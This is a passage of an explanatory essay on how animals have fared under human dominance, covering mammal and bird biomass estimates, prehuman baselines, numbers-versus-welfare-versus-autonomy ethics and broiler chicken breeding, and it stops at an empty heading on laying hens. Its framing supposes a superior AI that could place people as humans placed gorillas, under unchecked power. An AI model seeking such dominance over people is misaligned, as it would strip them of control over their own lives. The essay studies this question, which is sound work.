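# How animal species have fared under human dominance, and what that suggests about people under a superior AI

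## What has human dominance done to the balance of animal life?

People shape the lives of broiler chickens, city rats and gorillas in very different ways. Breeders have selected broilers for fast growth, and the birds live for some weeks in a shed, where a farmer decides what they eat and when they die. Rats feed on refuse in buildings and sewers, and city governments spend money every year trying to get rid of them. Gorillas live wild in the forests of central Africa, and their survival depends on whether people clear those forests, hunt in them or guard them. Chickens have become the most numerous birds on Earth, rats have spread to almost everywhere people have settled, and both species of gorilla are in danger of dying out.

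Human dominance is the condition in which human decisions settle the numbers, range and living conditions of most other large animals. It does not require a plan, and nobody intended the spread of the rat. Under this condition each species has a role, which is the place it holds in relation to people. Seven roles cover most cases:

- Farmed: people breed and keep the animal for meat, milk, eggs, wool or hides, as they do cattle and broilers.
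- Working: people keep it for its labour, as they do donkeys and sheepdogs.
- Companion: people keep it for its company, as they do most pet cats.
- Commensal: it lives off human buildings, food or waste, though nobody keeps or invites it. Rats and pigeons are the familiar cases.
- Displaced: it loses ground because people want its land or food for something else.
- Persecuted: people set out to kill it, as a threat, a pest or a prize.
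- Protected: laws, reserves or guards shield it from hunting and from the loss of its habitat.

A species can have several roles at once, or move from one to another. People displace gorillas in some districts and protect them in others. The great whales went from being hunted to being protected within a few decades.

People who think about the future of artificial intelligence look to this record because it is the largest body of evidence on what happens to other creatures when one kind surpasses them in the abilities that confer power. Humans gained control over the gorilla's future by planning and cooperating better, not by being stronger, and the gorilla's interests have since counted only as far as people chose to consider them. A superior AI, meaning one or more AI systems that exceed people in nearly every ability that confers power, might put people in a comparable position, and writers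 on AI often use the gorilla to make this point. A writer who chose the cow, the cat or the rat would draw a different picture, so the comparison needs an account of how animals in general have fared.

### The change in weight since 1850

The broadest accounts use biomass, the total weight of all living members of a group. Biomass allows comparison between animals as different as whales and mice, and it roughly tracks how much food a group eats. Many of the available figures come from one laboratory, Ron Milo's at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel. In *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), Lior Greenspoon and colleagues at the laboratory estimate that the world's wild mammals had a live weight of about 200 million tonnes (Mt) in the 1850s, roughly the same as people and their domesticated mammals together. (A domesticated species is one that differs genetically from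 its wild ancestor because people have controlled its breeding for many generations.) Since then, the wild total has fallen by more than half, while the total for people and domesticated mammals has grown to about 1,100 Mt.

According to *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a press summary from the Weizmann Institute of Science, the world's wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes in total. Most of the loss since 1850 was at sea, where the total weight of marine mammals fell by some 70%, from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, chiefly because of industrial hunting in the mid-twentieth century. The great whales have only partly recovered since commercial whaling was banned about forty years ago. African elephants alone weighed about as much in 1850 as all wild land mammals do now. Since then, the total weight of people has risen by roughly 700% and that of domesticated mammals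 by 400%.

*The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, breaks the present total down into the weights below. Dividing each weight by the total gives the shares.

| Group | Weight (Mt) | Share of all mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 420 | 38% |
| People | 390 | 35% |
| Other livestock (buffalo, sheep, pigs, goats, horses and others) | 210 | 19% |
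| Dogs | 20 | 2% |
| Cats | 2 | 0.2% |
| Wild marine mammals | 39 | 3.5% |
| Wild land mammals | 22 | 2% |

Wild mammals now make up 61 Mt of a total of about 1,100 Mt, or 5.5%, down from half in the 1850s. Their share fell partly because their own mass shrank, but more because the mass of people and livestock grew. If wild mammals had stayed at 200 Mt, they would still be only 15% of the total today. If people and livestock had stayed at 200 Mt while wild mammals fell to 60 Mt, the wild share would be 23%. The two changes are connected, since much of the pasture and cropland that feeds people and livestock used to feed wild mammals.

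Human decisions have also affected the balance among the remaining wild mammals. Ten species account for about 40% of the weight of wild land mammals, and the white-tailed deer of the Americas contributes the most, at 2.7 million tonnes. Greenspoon and colleagues note that four of the ten are deer that have probably gained from the decline of wolves and other predators. In some places people now cull white-tailed deer and wild boar as pests. About 30% of wild land mammal species live in plantations, towns and other human-dominated places as well as in natural habitat.

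Poultry now also outweigh wild birds. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that poultry, mostly chickens, contain about 0.005 gigatonnes of carbon and wild birds 0.002. Carbon makes up about a sixth of live weight, so this is roughly 30 million tonnes of poultry and 12 million tonnes of wild birds.

### How researchers weigh the world's animals

Greenspoon and colleagues estimated the biomass of people by multiplying the United Nations' population figures by an average weight of 50 kg across adults and children. For livestock, they multiplied head counts from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization by typical weights for each region. Small differences in assumptions change the results. In *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025) assumed 54 kg per person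 and so got 430 Mt of people, 40 Mt more than the earlier paper. The dog figure is based on nearly a billion animals, including strays, at 22 kg each. Hannah Ritchie and Fiona Spooner checked it for Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) and thought anything from 15 to 20 Mt plausible.

Nobody has counted most wild mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues found global population reports for 392 land species, about 6% of the total. Most of the reports came from the Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's register of extinction risk. These species tend to be large and closely watched, and together they weigh 12 Mt. For the other 4,413 species, the researchers used a statistical model trained on the counted ones. It predicts a species' average population density across its range from traits such as body mass, place in the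 food chain and Red List category. The researchers multiplied this density by the area of suitable habitat and by mean body weight. They assumed that 40% of animals are young and weigh half as much as an adult, so the mean is 0.8 of an adult's weight. The modelled species add about 10 Mt.

The model's prediction for any single species is poor. Its typical error was a factor of about five and a half (1.7 on a natural logarithmic scale). For mammals under 1 kg, where the researchers used a simpler model, it was a factor of ten (2.3 on the same scale). The estimated total is more reliable, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel and a few large, well-counted species make up much of it. Greenspoon and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 38 Mt for wild land mammals and 20 to 80 Mt for marine ones. The wild share of mammal biomass would be 3% if both were at the bottom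 of their ranges and 10% if both were at the top.

Luca Santini and two colleagues objected to the method itself. They multiplied population densities from local field studies by the size of each species' range and arrived at 55 Mt for 158 land species alone. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al.*, answered that biologists mostly study animals where they are plentiful, so local densities overstate the average. Santini's method would make the blue wildebeest, one of the best-monitored animals in the world, ten times as numerous as experts believe, and eastern grey kangaroos would outnumber Australians 20 to 1. The answer is convincing for large, well-surveyed species, ten of which make up about 85% of the 55 Mt, but it leaves the numbers of small and uncounted species as uncertain as before. Even 55 Mt, though, would be only about 5% of the weight of all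 land mammals.

The total mass of wild birds is harder to estimate. Bar-On and colleagues used two methods, which gave 24 Mt and 5 Mt, and took the geometric mean. Rosenberg and colleagues now use a figure of about 3 Mt. Poultry outweigh wild birds on all of these estimates, but they could weigh anywhere from 1.25 to 10 times as much, a range too wide to support a ratio as exact as "three to one".

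### How much did wild animals weigh before people?

The 1850s are a late starting point, because people had by then been killing large animals for tens of thousands of years. Of 57 species of plant-eater weighing a tonne or more, only 11 have survived to the present, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. Nobody measured wild mammal populations before the killing began, so researchers have to estimate a baseline to say how far they have fallen since.

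The most widely used figure goes back to *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions*, a 2008 paper by the palaeobiologist Anthony Barnosky. He estimated the biomass of each species from patterns in living animals. Larger animals live at lower densities, and a large species typically occupies 7 to 9% of its continent. For a one-tonne plant-eater in Australia, the equation relating density to body size gives about half an animal per square kilometre. Over an assumed range of about 600,000 square kilometres, the species would have numbered some 300,000 and weighed 0.3 Mt in total. Barnosky added up such estimates for living and extinct species above 44 kg and called the result only "an order-of-magnitude indication" of how biomass changed.

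Bar-On and colleagues used Barnosky's figure for the prehuman biomass of wild land mammals, about 0.02 gigatonnes of carbon. They compared it with 0.003 gigatonnes today and concluded that this biomass had fallen about sevenfold, while that of all mammals, including people, livestock and whales, had grown fourfold. They too warned that prehuman values are very hard to estimate, but many who repeated the numbers left out the warning. Our World in Data converts Barnosky's figure to about 120 million tonnes of live weight, whereas critics of the baseline convert it to 200 million.

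Those critics, Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023), argue in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* that the figure is far too low. They cite conservative estimates of about 10 tonnes of plant-eating mammals per square kilometre on the mammoth steppe, the cold grassland that once covered much of the far north. At its greatest extent of 30 million square kilometres, the steppe would have held 300 Mt, more than Barnosky's total for the whole world. They find similar densities in the Serengeti today (11.6 tonnes), among the livestock of Spain around 1750 (10.7) and among the plains bison of North America before 1800 (10.3). They therefore apply 10 tonnes per square kilometre to the 62 million square kilometres that they think grazing animals could have kept open, and 1 tonne to another 71 million of drier land and rainforest, which gives a total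 of about 700 Mt. Smith and colleagues had earlier estimated about 800 Mt by relating herbivore numbers to the methane in ancient ice.

Ten tonnes is a high figure to apply so widely. Several of the places it is based on are famous for their herds, so it is open to the same criticism that Greenspoon's group made of Santini. Manzano and colleagues cite a lower average, 6.8 to 7.8 tonnes, for the more productive protected areas of Africa, though they argue that farmland around the parks blocks migration and keeps that average down. Using 7 tonnes instead of 10 would reduce their total to about 500 Mt, which is still two and a half to four times Barnosky's.

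Genetic evidence has not settled how much large land animals once weighed. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructed the past population sizes of 139 large species from variation in their genomes. It estimated a total for all large land animals of about 0.03 gigatonnes of carbon, or 200 million tonnes of live weight, more than 100,000 years ago, and a loss of 95% since then. The factor used to convert genetic variation into numbers of animals came from present-day counts. Basing it instead on historical estimates of bison and elephants gave a baseline of 3 gigatonnes of carbon, a hundred times higher and far more than all mammals weigh today.

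A higher baseline makes the loss of wild land mammals greater and the growth of livestock less remarkable. Against a baseline of 120 Mt, the present 22 Mt of wild land mammals is a loss of about 80%, and people have multiplied the total weight of land mammals ninefold. Against 700 Mt, the loss is 97% and the total has grown by only half. If the low baseline is right, people have mainly added animals, using fertiliser, better crops and fossil fuel, whereas if the high one is right, they have largely replaced wild grazing animals with livestock. Estimates since 2008 tend to support a baseline higher than Barnosky's, but they vary too much to establish how much higher.

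### Weight, heads and species

Measuring animals by weight favours large ones, and counting individuals or species ranks them differently. Bats make up a fifth of wild land mammal species and two-thirds of the individuals, yet less than a tenth of the weight. The three elephant species together weigh about as much as all 1,200 or so bat species. Rodents and bats make up more than 90% of wild mammals by number, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild mammals* (2025), while deer, boar and other even-hoofed mammals make up half of the weight.

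Total weight is also a poor guide to numbers among the animals that people keep. Cattle together weigh about fourteen times as much as poultry, but poultry are far more numerous because a single cow weighs as much as a few hundred chickens. Cattle take up the most feed and land, but anyone concerned with how farmed animals live has more reason to start with chickens, because each bird has a life of its own however little it weighs.

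City rats weigh very little in total. Greenspoon and colleagues left the black rat, the brown rat and the house mouse out of their wild total because these animals live so densely in towns. Our World in Data lists rats and mice with pets and puts their weight at about a tenth of that of the world's cats. Gorillas weigh even less, since all wild primates together weigh under 1 Mt. In a list of species, however, gorillas count for twice as much as all the world's chickens, because there are two gorilla species and one chicken species.

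Species counts are also limited because they fall only when the last animal of a species dies. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, marine mammals have lost some 70% of their combined weight since the 1850s, but only about 2% of their species have gone extinct. The list of known mammal species is even growing, because taxonomists keep dividing old species into new ones. Extinction rates and the Living Planet Index, which averages proportional changes in monitored vertebrate populations since 1970, can show different trends from all of these measures.

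Rosenberg and colleagues also measured movement, multiplying a group's total weight by the distance it travels in a year. People come to about 4,000 gigatonne-kilometres, over 40 times the best estimate for all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects, spiders and their relatives) combined. Most of that is travel in cars and aircraft, so walking is a fairer comparison. People on foot account for about 600 gigatonne-kilometres and the wild animals for about 100, although the upper bound for the animals is about 700.

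People and livestock make up a much smaller share of animal life when the comparison extends beyond mammals and birds. Bar-On and colleagues estimate the mass of all animals at about 2 gigatonnes of carbon, with wide uncertainty. Arthropods make up about half of that and fish about a third, while people and livestock together make up 8%. Termites alone weigh about as much as humanity. Nematodes, which are tiny worms, outnumber every other kind of animal but make up about 1% of the total mass.

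## Should a species' fate be judged by its numbers, its welfare or its autonomy?

Head counts, weights and lists of species show how many animals there are and of what kinds. Whether a species has done well also depends on what we think is good for it. People who argue over the fate of farmed animals often agree on the facts but disagree about what is good for the animals.

The simplest standard is numbers. By this standard a species does well if it survives and multiplies or, in evolutionary terms, if it leaves more copies of its genes. The standard applies to a line of descent rather than to individual animals. A line of descent has no feelings, and it can grow while every animal in it suffers.

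Welfare is how well or badly an animal's life goes for the animal itself. Because it applies to individuals, judging a species by welfare means combining many lives into one figure. That figure can be an average or a total, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

Autonomy is the extent to which an animal or a population controls how it lives, including where it moves and with whom it breeds. A single cat can have more or less of it. For a species, it applies mainly to populations that feed, breed and organise themselves without human direction, as wolf packs and gorilla groups do.

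### A worked example

Suppose a species consists of 1,000 wild animals with an average lifetime welfare of +2, where zero is a life neither good nor bad for the animal. People domesticate the species, and centuries later there are 1,000,000 farmed animals and no wild ones. In one version, the farmed animals have bad lives, averaging −1, and in the other, their lives are barely worth living, averaging +0.1.

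| | 1,000 wild animals | 1,000,000 farmed, bad lives | 1,000,000 farmed, lives slightly worth living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average welfare | +2 | −1 | +0.1 |
| Total welfare | +2,000 | −1,000,000 | +100,000 |
| Autonomy | Full | None | None |

If the farmed lives are bad, only someone who judged by numbers alone could call the outcome a success. Numbers rise a thousandfold, but total welfare falls from +2,000 to −1,000,000. The growth makes the outcome worse because each extra animal adds another bad life.

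If the farmed lives are slightly worth living, total welfare is fifty times what it was in the wild, although the average has dropped by 95%. Total welfare is higher on the farm at any average above +0.002, so a small disagreement about whether farmed lives fall just above or just below zero can reverse the verdict. The animals have lost their autonomy in either case.

Judging a species by either its total or its average welfare can give troubling results. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that, for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living has higher total welfare. He called this the repugnant conclusion. With averages, adding 1,000,000 animals with a welfare of −1 to 1,000 animals at −2 raises the average, even though every added life is bad. The choice between total and average matters less if farmed animals have bad lives, since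 farming then looks bad on both measures.

### Domestication as a bargain

The journalist Stephen Budiansky made the best-known case that domestication benefited the animals, in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992). *Why Animals Came in from the Cold*, a review of the book in First Things, summarizes his argument that some animals began to live near people because they found food and protection there. The less fearful ones left the most young, and over many generations their descendants came to stay as tame and playful as juveniles into adulthood. They lost the ability to live on their own, but they multiplied while their wild relatives declined. Budiansky thinks that horses would be extinct without domestication. In his view, the choice to live together was mutual, and people, as the dominant partner, are now responsible for the animals.

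This fits the history of some species better than others. Dogs and cats probably came to people in roughly this way. People seem to have started by managing the herds of sheep, goats and cattle they already hunted, and they caught horses and donkeys on purpose.

Palmer (1997), in *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract*, argues that "contract" is the wrong word even where the history is right, because the parties to a contract must understand it and agree to it, and animals can do neither. Palmer also rejects the idea that animals agreed tacitly by staying, or would have agreed if they had understood the terms, because consent means nothing without an alternative. Even Thomas Hobbes, whose seventeenth-century theory of the state gave rulers almost unlimited power, allowed subjects to disobey a ruler who threatened their lives. Most domesticated animals today have no such way out, even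 if their ancestors chose domestication, because breeding has changed their bodies and behaviour too much for them to survive in the wild.

Budiansky could stop calling domestication a contract and still say that the animals gained. Palmer's other question, about who gained, is more damaging. Budiansky points to the growth in populations of domesticated species, but it is unclear that a species can be better off at all. Palmer imagines invaders from space who breed people in huge numbers and select them for fat, docility and large babies. The human lineage would flourish, but few people would say that humanity had benefited.

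Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, also distinguishes how a lineage fares from how its individual members fare. In *Were animals the main victims of history?*, he compares 1.5 billion cattle with about 80,000 giraffes and grants that domesticated species are an evolutionary success, but adds that cows and chickens are "among the most miserable creatures that ever lived". In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he says that one of the last wild rhinoceroses is probably more satisfied than a calf fattened in a tiny box, and that the rarity of its species does not make it less satisfied.

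Harari's reply succeeds against anyone who treats numbers as proof of a good life. It does not show that farmed animals are miserable, which depends on evidence about particular animals and farms. Pollan (2002), in *An Animal's Place*, agrees with much of what Harari says about modern farming, and describes American egg and pig farms as places of constant frustration and pain. He still defends the bargain, calling domestication a great success from the animals' point of view, "at least until our own time". Budiansky accepts that people can break the bargain by giving domesticated animals less shelter or protection than they would have had in the wild. That standard is low, because a farm can meet it by keeping hens in cages, where they are safe from foxes.

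Numbers that depend on this kind of bargain are also less secure than they look, because a farmed species stays numerous only as long as people want what it produces. Its population size is a poor guide to whether it could survive a change in human tastes.

### The logic of the larder

Some defenders of meat-eating argue that an animal benefits from being bred for food because it would otherwise never have lived. Leslie Stephen, a Victorian writer, wrote, "The pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon." Henry Salt, an English vegetarian campaigner, attacked the remark in *The Philosopher and the Pig* (1896) and later called this kind of reasoning "the logic of the larder".

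Salt's main objection is that the argument compares existence with non-existence, and "of non-existence we can predicate nothing" (*A Metaphysic of the Larder*, 1923). Before the pig exists, there is no pig to benefit, so breeding it does it no favour and earns the farmer no gratitude. Salt also objected that the argument would excuse almost anything. In a House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting in 1883, Sir Herbert Maxwell said that a blue rock, a kind of pigeon, would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster answered that the House had to consider a blue rock that already existed, not one that did not yet exist. Maxwell's argument was also used by fox-hunters, and by scientists who bred guinea pigs for experiments.

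If nobody can compare existing with not existing, as the objection about non-existence holds, then Salt cannot say that a hen bred into a wretched life would have been better off unborn. He can still say that her life is bad and that her keeper is to blame for it. The objection also does not affect people who judge by total welfare, because they need to claim only that a world with more good lives is better, not that any pig has benefited from existing.

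Salt's point about excuses is harder to answer. Even if creating a life is good, it does not entitle the creator to treat that life as he pleases, any more than having a child entitles a parent to. A farmer who could give pigs lives at +2 cannot justify giving them lives at +0.1 by saying that this is better than nothing. And if the animals' lives are below zero, the larder argument fails because creating them did not benefit them.

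Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation* (1975), accepts part of the argument. Pollan told him about Polyface, a Virginia farm where hens follow the cattle across the pasture and pigs root through compost. Singer agreed that it was better for these animals to have lived and died than never to have lived. If slaughter is painless and the farmer replaces each animal with another that is just as happy, total welfare does not fall. Philosophers call this the replaceability argument, and according to The New York Review of Books, Salt was the first to discuss it seriously. Singer makes an exception for animals that have preferences about their own future, and Pollan thinks this applies more clearly to pigs than to chickens. Singer also doubted that many farms could stay like Polyface under commercial pressure.

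A full count would include the animals that farming displaces. Pasture and feed crops take up land where wild animals could live, so anyone making the larder argument has to subtract whatever good those animals' lives would have contained. They can also count any suffering avoided. The EA Forum's *Logic of the larder* reports a point by the researcher Carl Shulman concerning people who worry about both farmed and wild animals. If most wild lives are bad, and a vegan diet leaves room for more wild animals, then the diet adds to the number of bad lives.

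### Wild lives as a benchmark

Such comparisons require some idea of how good wild lives are. Budiansky counts freedom from predators, starvation and parasites as a large gain for domesticated animals. A sheep farmer told Pollan that a bear will eat a nursing ewe alive, starting with her udders. Singer, however, thinks a life of freedom is better than life on a farm.

Deaths like the ewe's are only part of the difficulty. Most people picture adults when they think of wild animals, but in many species few animals reach adulthood. In a population of constant size, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. If a pair of large mammals has six young, four die before breeding. If a frog lays 5,000 eggs in her life, about 4,998 die as eggs, tadpoles or young frogs.

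These early deaths could change the worked example. Suppose that the average of +2 describes only the 1,000 wild animals that grow up, and that another 5,000 die within days of birth from cold, hunger or predators. If each of those short lives is worth −0.5, they add up to −2,500, and the total for the wild population is −500 instead of +2,000. If each is worth −0.1, the total is still +1,500. Nobody knows the true value. Many animals die before they can feel anything, and those that live a few days have little time to suffer, but they also have little time for anything good to make up for a painful death.

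A much larger share of young die early among frogs and most fish than among gorillas or whales, which have few young and look after them for years. There is therefore no single value for "life in the wild" to compare with life on a farm, but these early deaths do show that freedom from human interference does not guarantee welfare.

The harshness of the wild is also a weak excuse for bad farms. As Palmer points out, domestication has removed the wild as an option for most of the animals concerned, so keeping a dairy cow in a shed does not spare her the life of a wild ox. Her alternatives are better or worse ways of being kept, and for calves not yet conceived the alternative is never to exist.

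### Autonomy and non-domination

Someone who judged only by welfare would have no complaint about a zoo in which every animal was content. Those who feel that something is still missing can draw on the idea of non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even when the other uses it kindly. The philosopher Philip Pettit made it the centre of his theory of freedom in *Republicanism* (1997), and Robert Sparrow has since applied it to AI. Cochrane (2009), in *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?*, explains it with the example of a slave whose master never interferes. The slave is free if freedom means only that nobody interferes, but not on Pettit's account, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

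Applied to animals, this standard is much more demanding than autonomy. Gorillas in a reserve run their own lives from day to day, but a government could open the forest to loggers, and they could not stop it. Most large wild animals are in this position. The law can restrain individual people. The Animal Welfare Act, in force in England and Wales since 2007, requires keepers to provide suitable housing and food, protect their animals from pain and let them behave normally. But animals cannot enforce the Act or stop Parliament from repealing it, so they remain in the power of people as a whole.

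In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka describe a political order that would give animals firmer standing. They think domesticated animals should be citizens, because people brought them into human society and made them depend on it. They would have a right to live there, to have their good count in public decisions, and to have a say through people who know them well enough to tell what they want. Pigeons, rats, urban foxes and other undomesticated animals that live among people would be denizens, rather like foreign residents, with a secure right to stay but a weaker claim to care. Animals in the wild would form sovereign communities with a right to their territory. People could help them in a disaster but could not take over their land or manage their lives. Current practice is far from this, since farmers kill domesticated animals for food, cities poison rats and pigeons,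 and loggers and settlers occupy wild animals' territory.

Early death among wild animals is a problem for the idea of wild sovereignty. In *Zoopolis, Interventions, and the State of Nature*, Oscar Horta (2013) argues that a human country where nearly all children died soon after birth would count as a failed state, and that outsiders would have good reason to intervene. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that wild animals are competent to deal with the risks of their own habitats, and that constant intervention would destroy the way of life it was meant to help. Their answer is more convincing for an adult wolf than for a tadpole, which can do little about the risks it faces.

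Cochrane doubts that liberty is good in itself for most animals, because he thinks it has that value only for beings that can form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. He compares a horse bred and trained for show-jumping with a human bred and trained for gymnastics. The training harms the gymnast even if she enjoys it, because it imposes on her a life that she could have chosen or refused. The horse cannot plan its life in this way, so people harm it only if its work or its stable makes it suffer. Similarly, a well-treated dog can pursue nearly all its desires under an owner's control, but a well-treated slave cannot decide how to live.

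Cochrane argues that for most animals liberty matters only as a means, chiefly to avoiding suffering. He makes a possible exception for great apes, whales and dolphins, which may be able to reflect on their own desires. Some philosophers hold that animals need freedom to live as their species naturally does, but Cochrane replies that this confuses a good specimen with a good life. A stag that fights for mates may be a better example of a stag, but the fight does it no good if it loses and dies of its wounds. Cochrane still opposes most animal farming, because he thinks that animals have rights not to suffer and not to be killed.

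Schmidt (2015), in *Why Animals have an Interest in Freedom*, shows that much of the case for freedom holds even if Cochrane is right about this. Keepers who take away an animal's freedom and supply what it needs directly have to know what it needs. Animals cannot tell them, individuals of the same species differ, and a grown pig wants different things from a piglet. So it is usually safest to leave animals more options. Schmidt gives the example of Tommy, a dog on a street in Santiago de Chile. One family fed him, but he came and went as he liked, visited the neighbours and spent much of the day barking at cars.

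Schmidt also argues that control over one's surroundings matters to animals, and cites a 1967 experiment by the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steve Maier. Two groups of dogs received identical electric shocks, but only one group could press a panel to stop the shocks for both. The dogs with control recovered quickly, while the others later showed signs of helplessness.

These arguments support a presumption in favour of freedom, but other goods can outweigh it. The argument from ignorance weakens as keepers learn more about their animals. The argument from control applies however much they learn, though a keeper could partly address it by offering animals choices inside an enclosure.

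*Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty* rejects Cochrane's requirement that a being be capable of reflection, and argues that any being capable of agency has an interest in being free from interference or domination. This is plausible for interference, which an animal can feel, but harder to accept for domination, because a hen cannot mind a power that nobody uses. Unchecked power still puts her at risk, since her good treatment depends on her owner's continued goodwill, but that is a concern about her future welfare.

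For most animals, then, welfare is the best single measure of how they have fared, and autonomy matters mainly because it affects welfare. People are different, on Cochrane's own account. They make plans for their lives and can know that someone else has the power to overrule them, so a life that would suit a dog could be bad for a person.

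## What happened to the animals people farm?

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every person. This figure comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which compiles data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The total was 1.85% higher than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Nearly nine in ten of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined.

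The table compares recent, rounded FAO counts of living animals with 2021 slaughter figures from Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day?* (2023). Dividing the number alive by the number slaughtered in a year gives a rough average lifespan.

| Animal | Alive at any time | Slaughtered in a year | Implied average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 27 billion | 74 billion | 4 months |
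| Pigs | 1 billion | 1.4 billion | 8 months |
| Sheep | 1.3 billion | 0.62 billion | 2 years |
| Goats | 1.1 billion | 0.50 billion | 2 years |
| Cattle | 1.6 billion | 0.33 billion | 5 years |

The true averages are lower, because slaughter figures leave out animals that die on the farm. They also leave out some 7 billion male chicks of egg-laying breeds a year, which hatcheries kill soon after hatching because they lay no eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. Javanaud and Poore (2026), in *Defining a Farmed Animal*, describe other gaps. The world agricultural census of 1930 covered bees but not chickens, and the FAO still counts farmed crocodiles as wild catch.

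Numbers for aquatic animals are much less certain. The FAO reports farmed fish by weight, so researchers must estimate how many fish make up each tonne. Sentient Media, a news site that covers animal farming, gives a range of 211 to 339 million killed a day, or 77 to 124 billion a year. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* (McKay and Shah, 2025) estimates that people slaughtered about 1.6 trillion broilers, fish, shrimp and insects in 2023. It forecasts that shrimp slaughter will grow by 230 billion, or 73%, by 2033, which implies a little over 300 billion in 2023. Insects account for most of the rest, around a trillion, counting only black soldier fly larvae and mealworms. For 2033, it forecasts 4.8 trillion insects, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 17.8 trillion. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the new insect-farming companies will make a profit.

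Farmed populations recover quickly from disasters as long as people want to eat them. African swine fever wiped out 28% of China's pigs in 2019, yet by 2022 world pork production had passed its earlier record, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2000–2022*. But demand may not last. In 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the number of chickens slaughtered to reach 82 billion in 2032 and then fall to 9 billion by 2122, largely because they thought meat substitutes and cultured meat would replace farmed chicken.

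### How people made the broiler

Farmers get more from each animal by breeding it for yield, keeping it indoors, feeding it cheap grain and killing it young. Broilers, the chickens people raise for meat, show how these steps depend on one another.

Until about a century ago, chicken meat was a by-product of the egg business, according to *Broiler genetics and the future outlook* (Siegel, 2023). By 1948 an American programme called the Chicken of Tomorrow was giving breeders certificates for better meat birds. Breeding has since become a specialised industry, and three companies now supply 90% of the world's broiler chicks, according to *The broiler chicken as a signal of a human reconfigured biosphere* (Bennett, Thomas and colleagues, 2018). Most farmers therefore don't choose which birds breed, and a decision at one company can change the bodies of billions of chickens. Commercial lines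 have lost at least half the genetic diversity of ancestral breeds.

Bennett and colleagues compared the widths of 486 chicken leg bones from 74 archaeological sites in London. The bone they used, the tibiotarsus, is the main bone of the lower leg, and its width roughly tracks body weight. From Roman times until about 1340, London's chickens were similar in size to the red junglefowl, their wild ancestor from South and South-East Asia. They grew larger between 1340 and 1650, then changed little until 1900. At six weeks old, some modern broilers have a tibiotarsus twice as wide as an adult junglefowl's.

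Broilers now grow about three times as fast as junglefowl. This trend comes from ten records of different breeds in different countries, so the overall rise is more reliable than any single point. Better feed could explain part of it. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported an experiment that isolated the effect of breeding. They raised two strains that had gone without commercial selection since 1957 and 1978 alongside a commercial strain from 2005, and gave all three the same feed. At eight weeks the birds weighed on average 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kg, so genetic change alone had more than quadrupled their weight between 1957 and 2005.

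Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, do best in a controlled environment. Chicks leave the hatchery at one day old for sheds that hold up to 50,000 birds, where the temperature stays between 32 and 35 °C for the first week. Heating and ventilation let farmers raise a tropical species in almost any climate. In the United States, 97% of broiler production comes from systems in which one company coordinates the breeding units, farms and slaughterhouses. The Sentience Institute, a research group, estimates that 74% of farmed land animals worldwide and 99% of those in the United States live on factory farms, according to Green Queen.

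Cereals make up about 60% of broiler feed. Maize contains a different balance of carbon isotopes from wheat and barley, so the change in diet shows up in the bones of modern birds. Selective breeding also reduced the amount of feed a broiler needs for each kilogram it gains. According to the National Chicken Council, the US industry association, a broiler in 1925 took 112 days to reach 1.1 kg and ate 4.7 kg of feed per kilogram gained. It now takes about 47 days to reach almost 3 kg and eats less than 2 kg per kilogram gained.

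Most farmers send broilers to slaughter at five to seven weeks, because older birds need more feed for each extra kilogram and take up shed space needed for the next flock. A captive junglefowl can live for 3 to 11 years, so a broiler gets about 1% to 5% of that potential lifespan, though many wild junglefowl also die young.

### What fast growth does to the bird

The breast and leg muscles of a broiler grow faster than its heart and lungs. Some birds develop ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen that often follows heart failure. The heavy breast also shifts the bird's balance forward, and many broilers become lame. Bennett and colleagues note that tibial dyschondroplasia, a growth disorder of the leg, is common in modern flocks, but no archaeologist has reported it in chicken remains. *The ‘sustainability gap’ of US broiler chicken production* identifies crowding and skin inflammation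 from wet litter as further problems on conventional American farms.

Early slaughter hides part of this damage. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which delaying broilers' slaughter from five weeks to nine raised the mortality rate sevenfold, and they conclude that broilers left to grow are unlikely to survive to maturity. Breeding companies keep the parents of broilers alive for more than a year, but only by restricting the birds' feed so severely that many are hungry for much of their lives.

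In a 2000 experiment, T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered lame and healthy broiler chickens two coloured feeds, one containing the painkiller carprofen. The lame birds chose more of the drugged feed than the healthy ones did, and the worse their lameness, the more of it they ate. This is good evidence that lameness causes pain that birds will act to relieve, rather than only making them clumsy, but it does not show how intense the pain is.

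### Laying hens and sows

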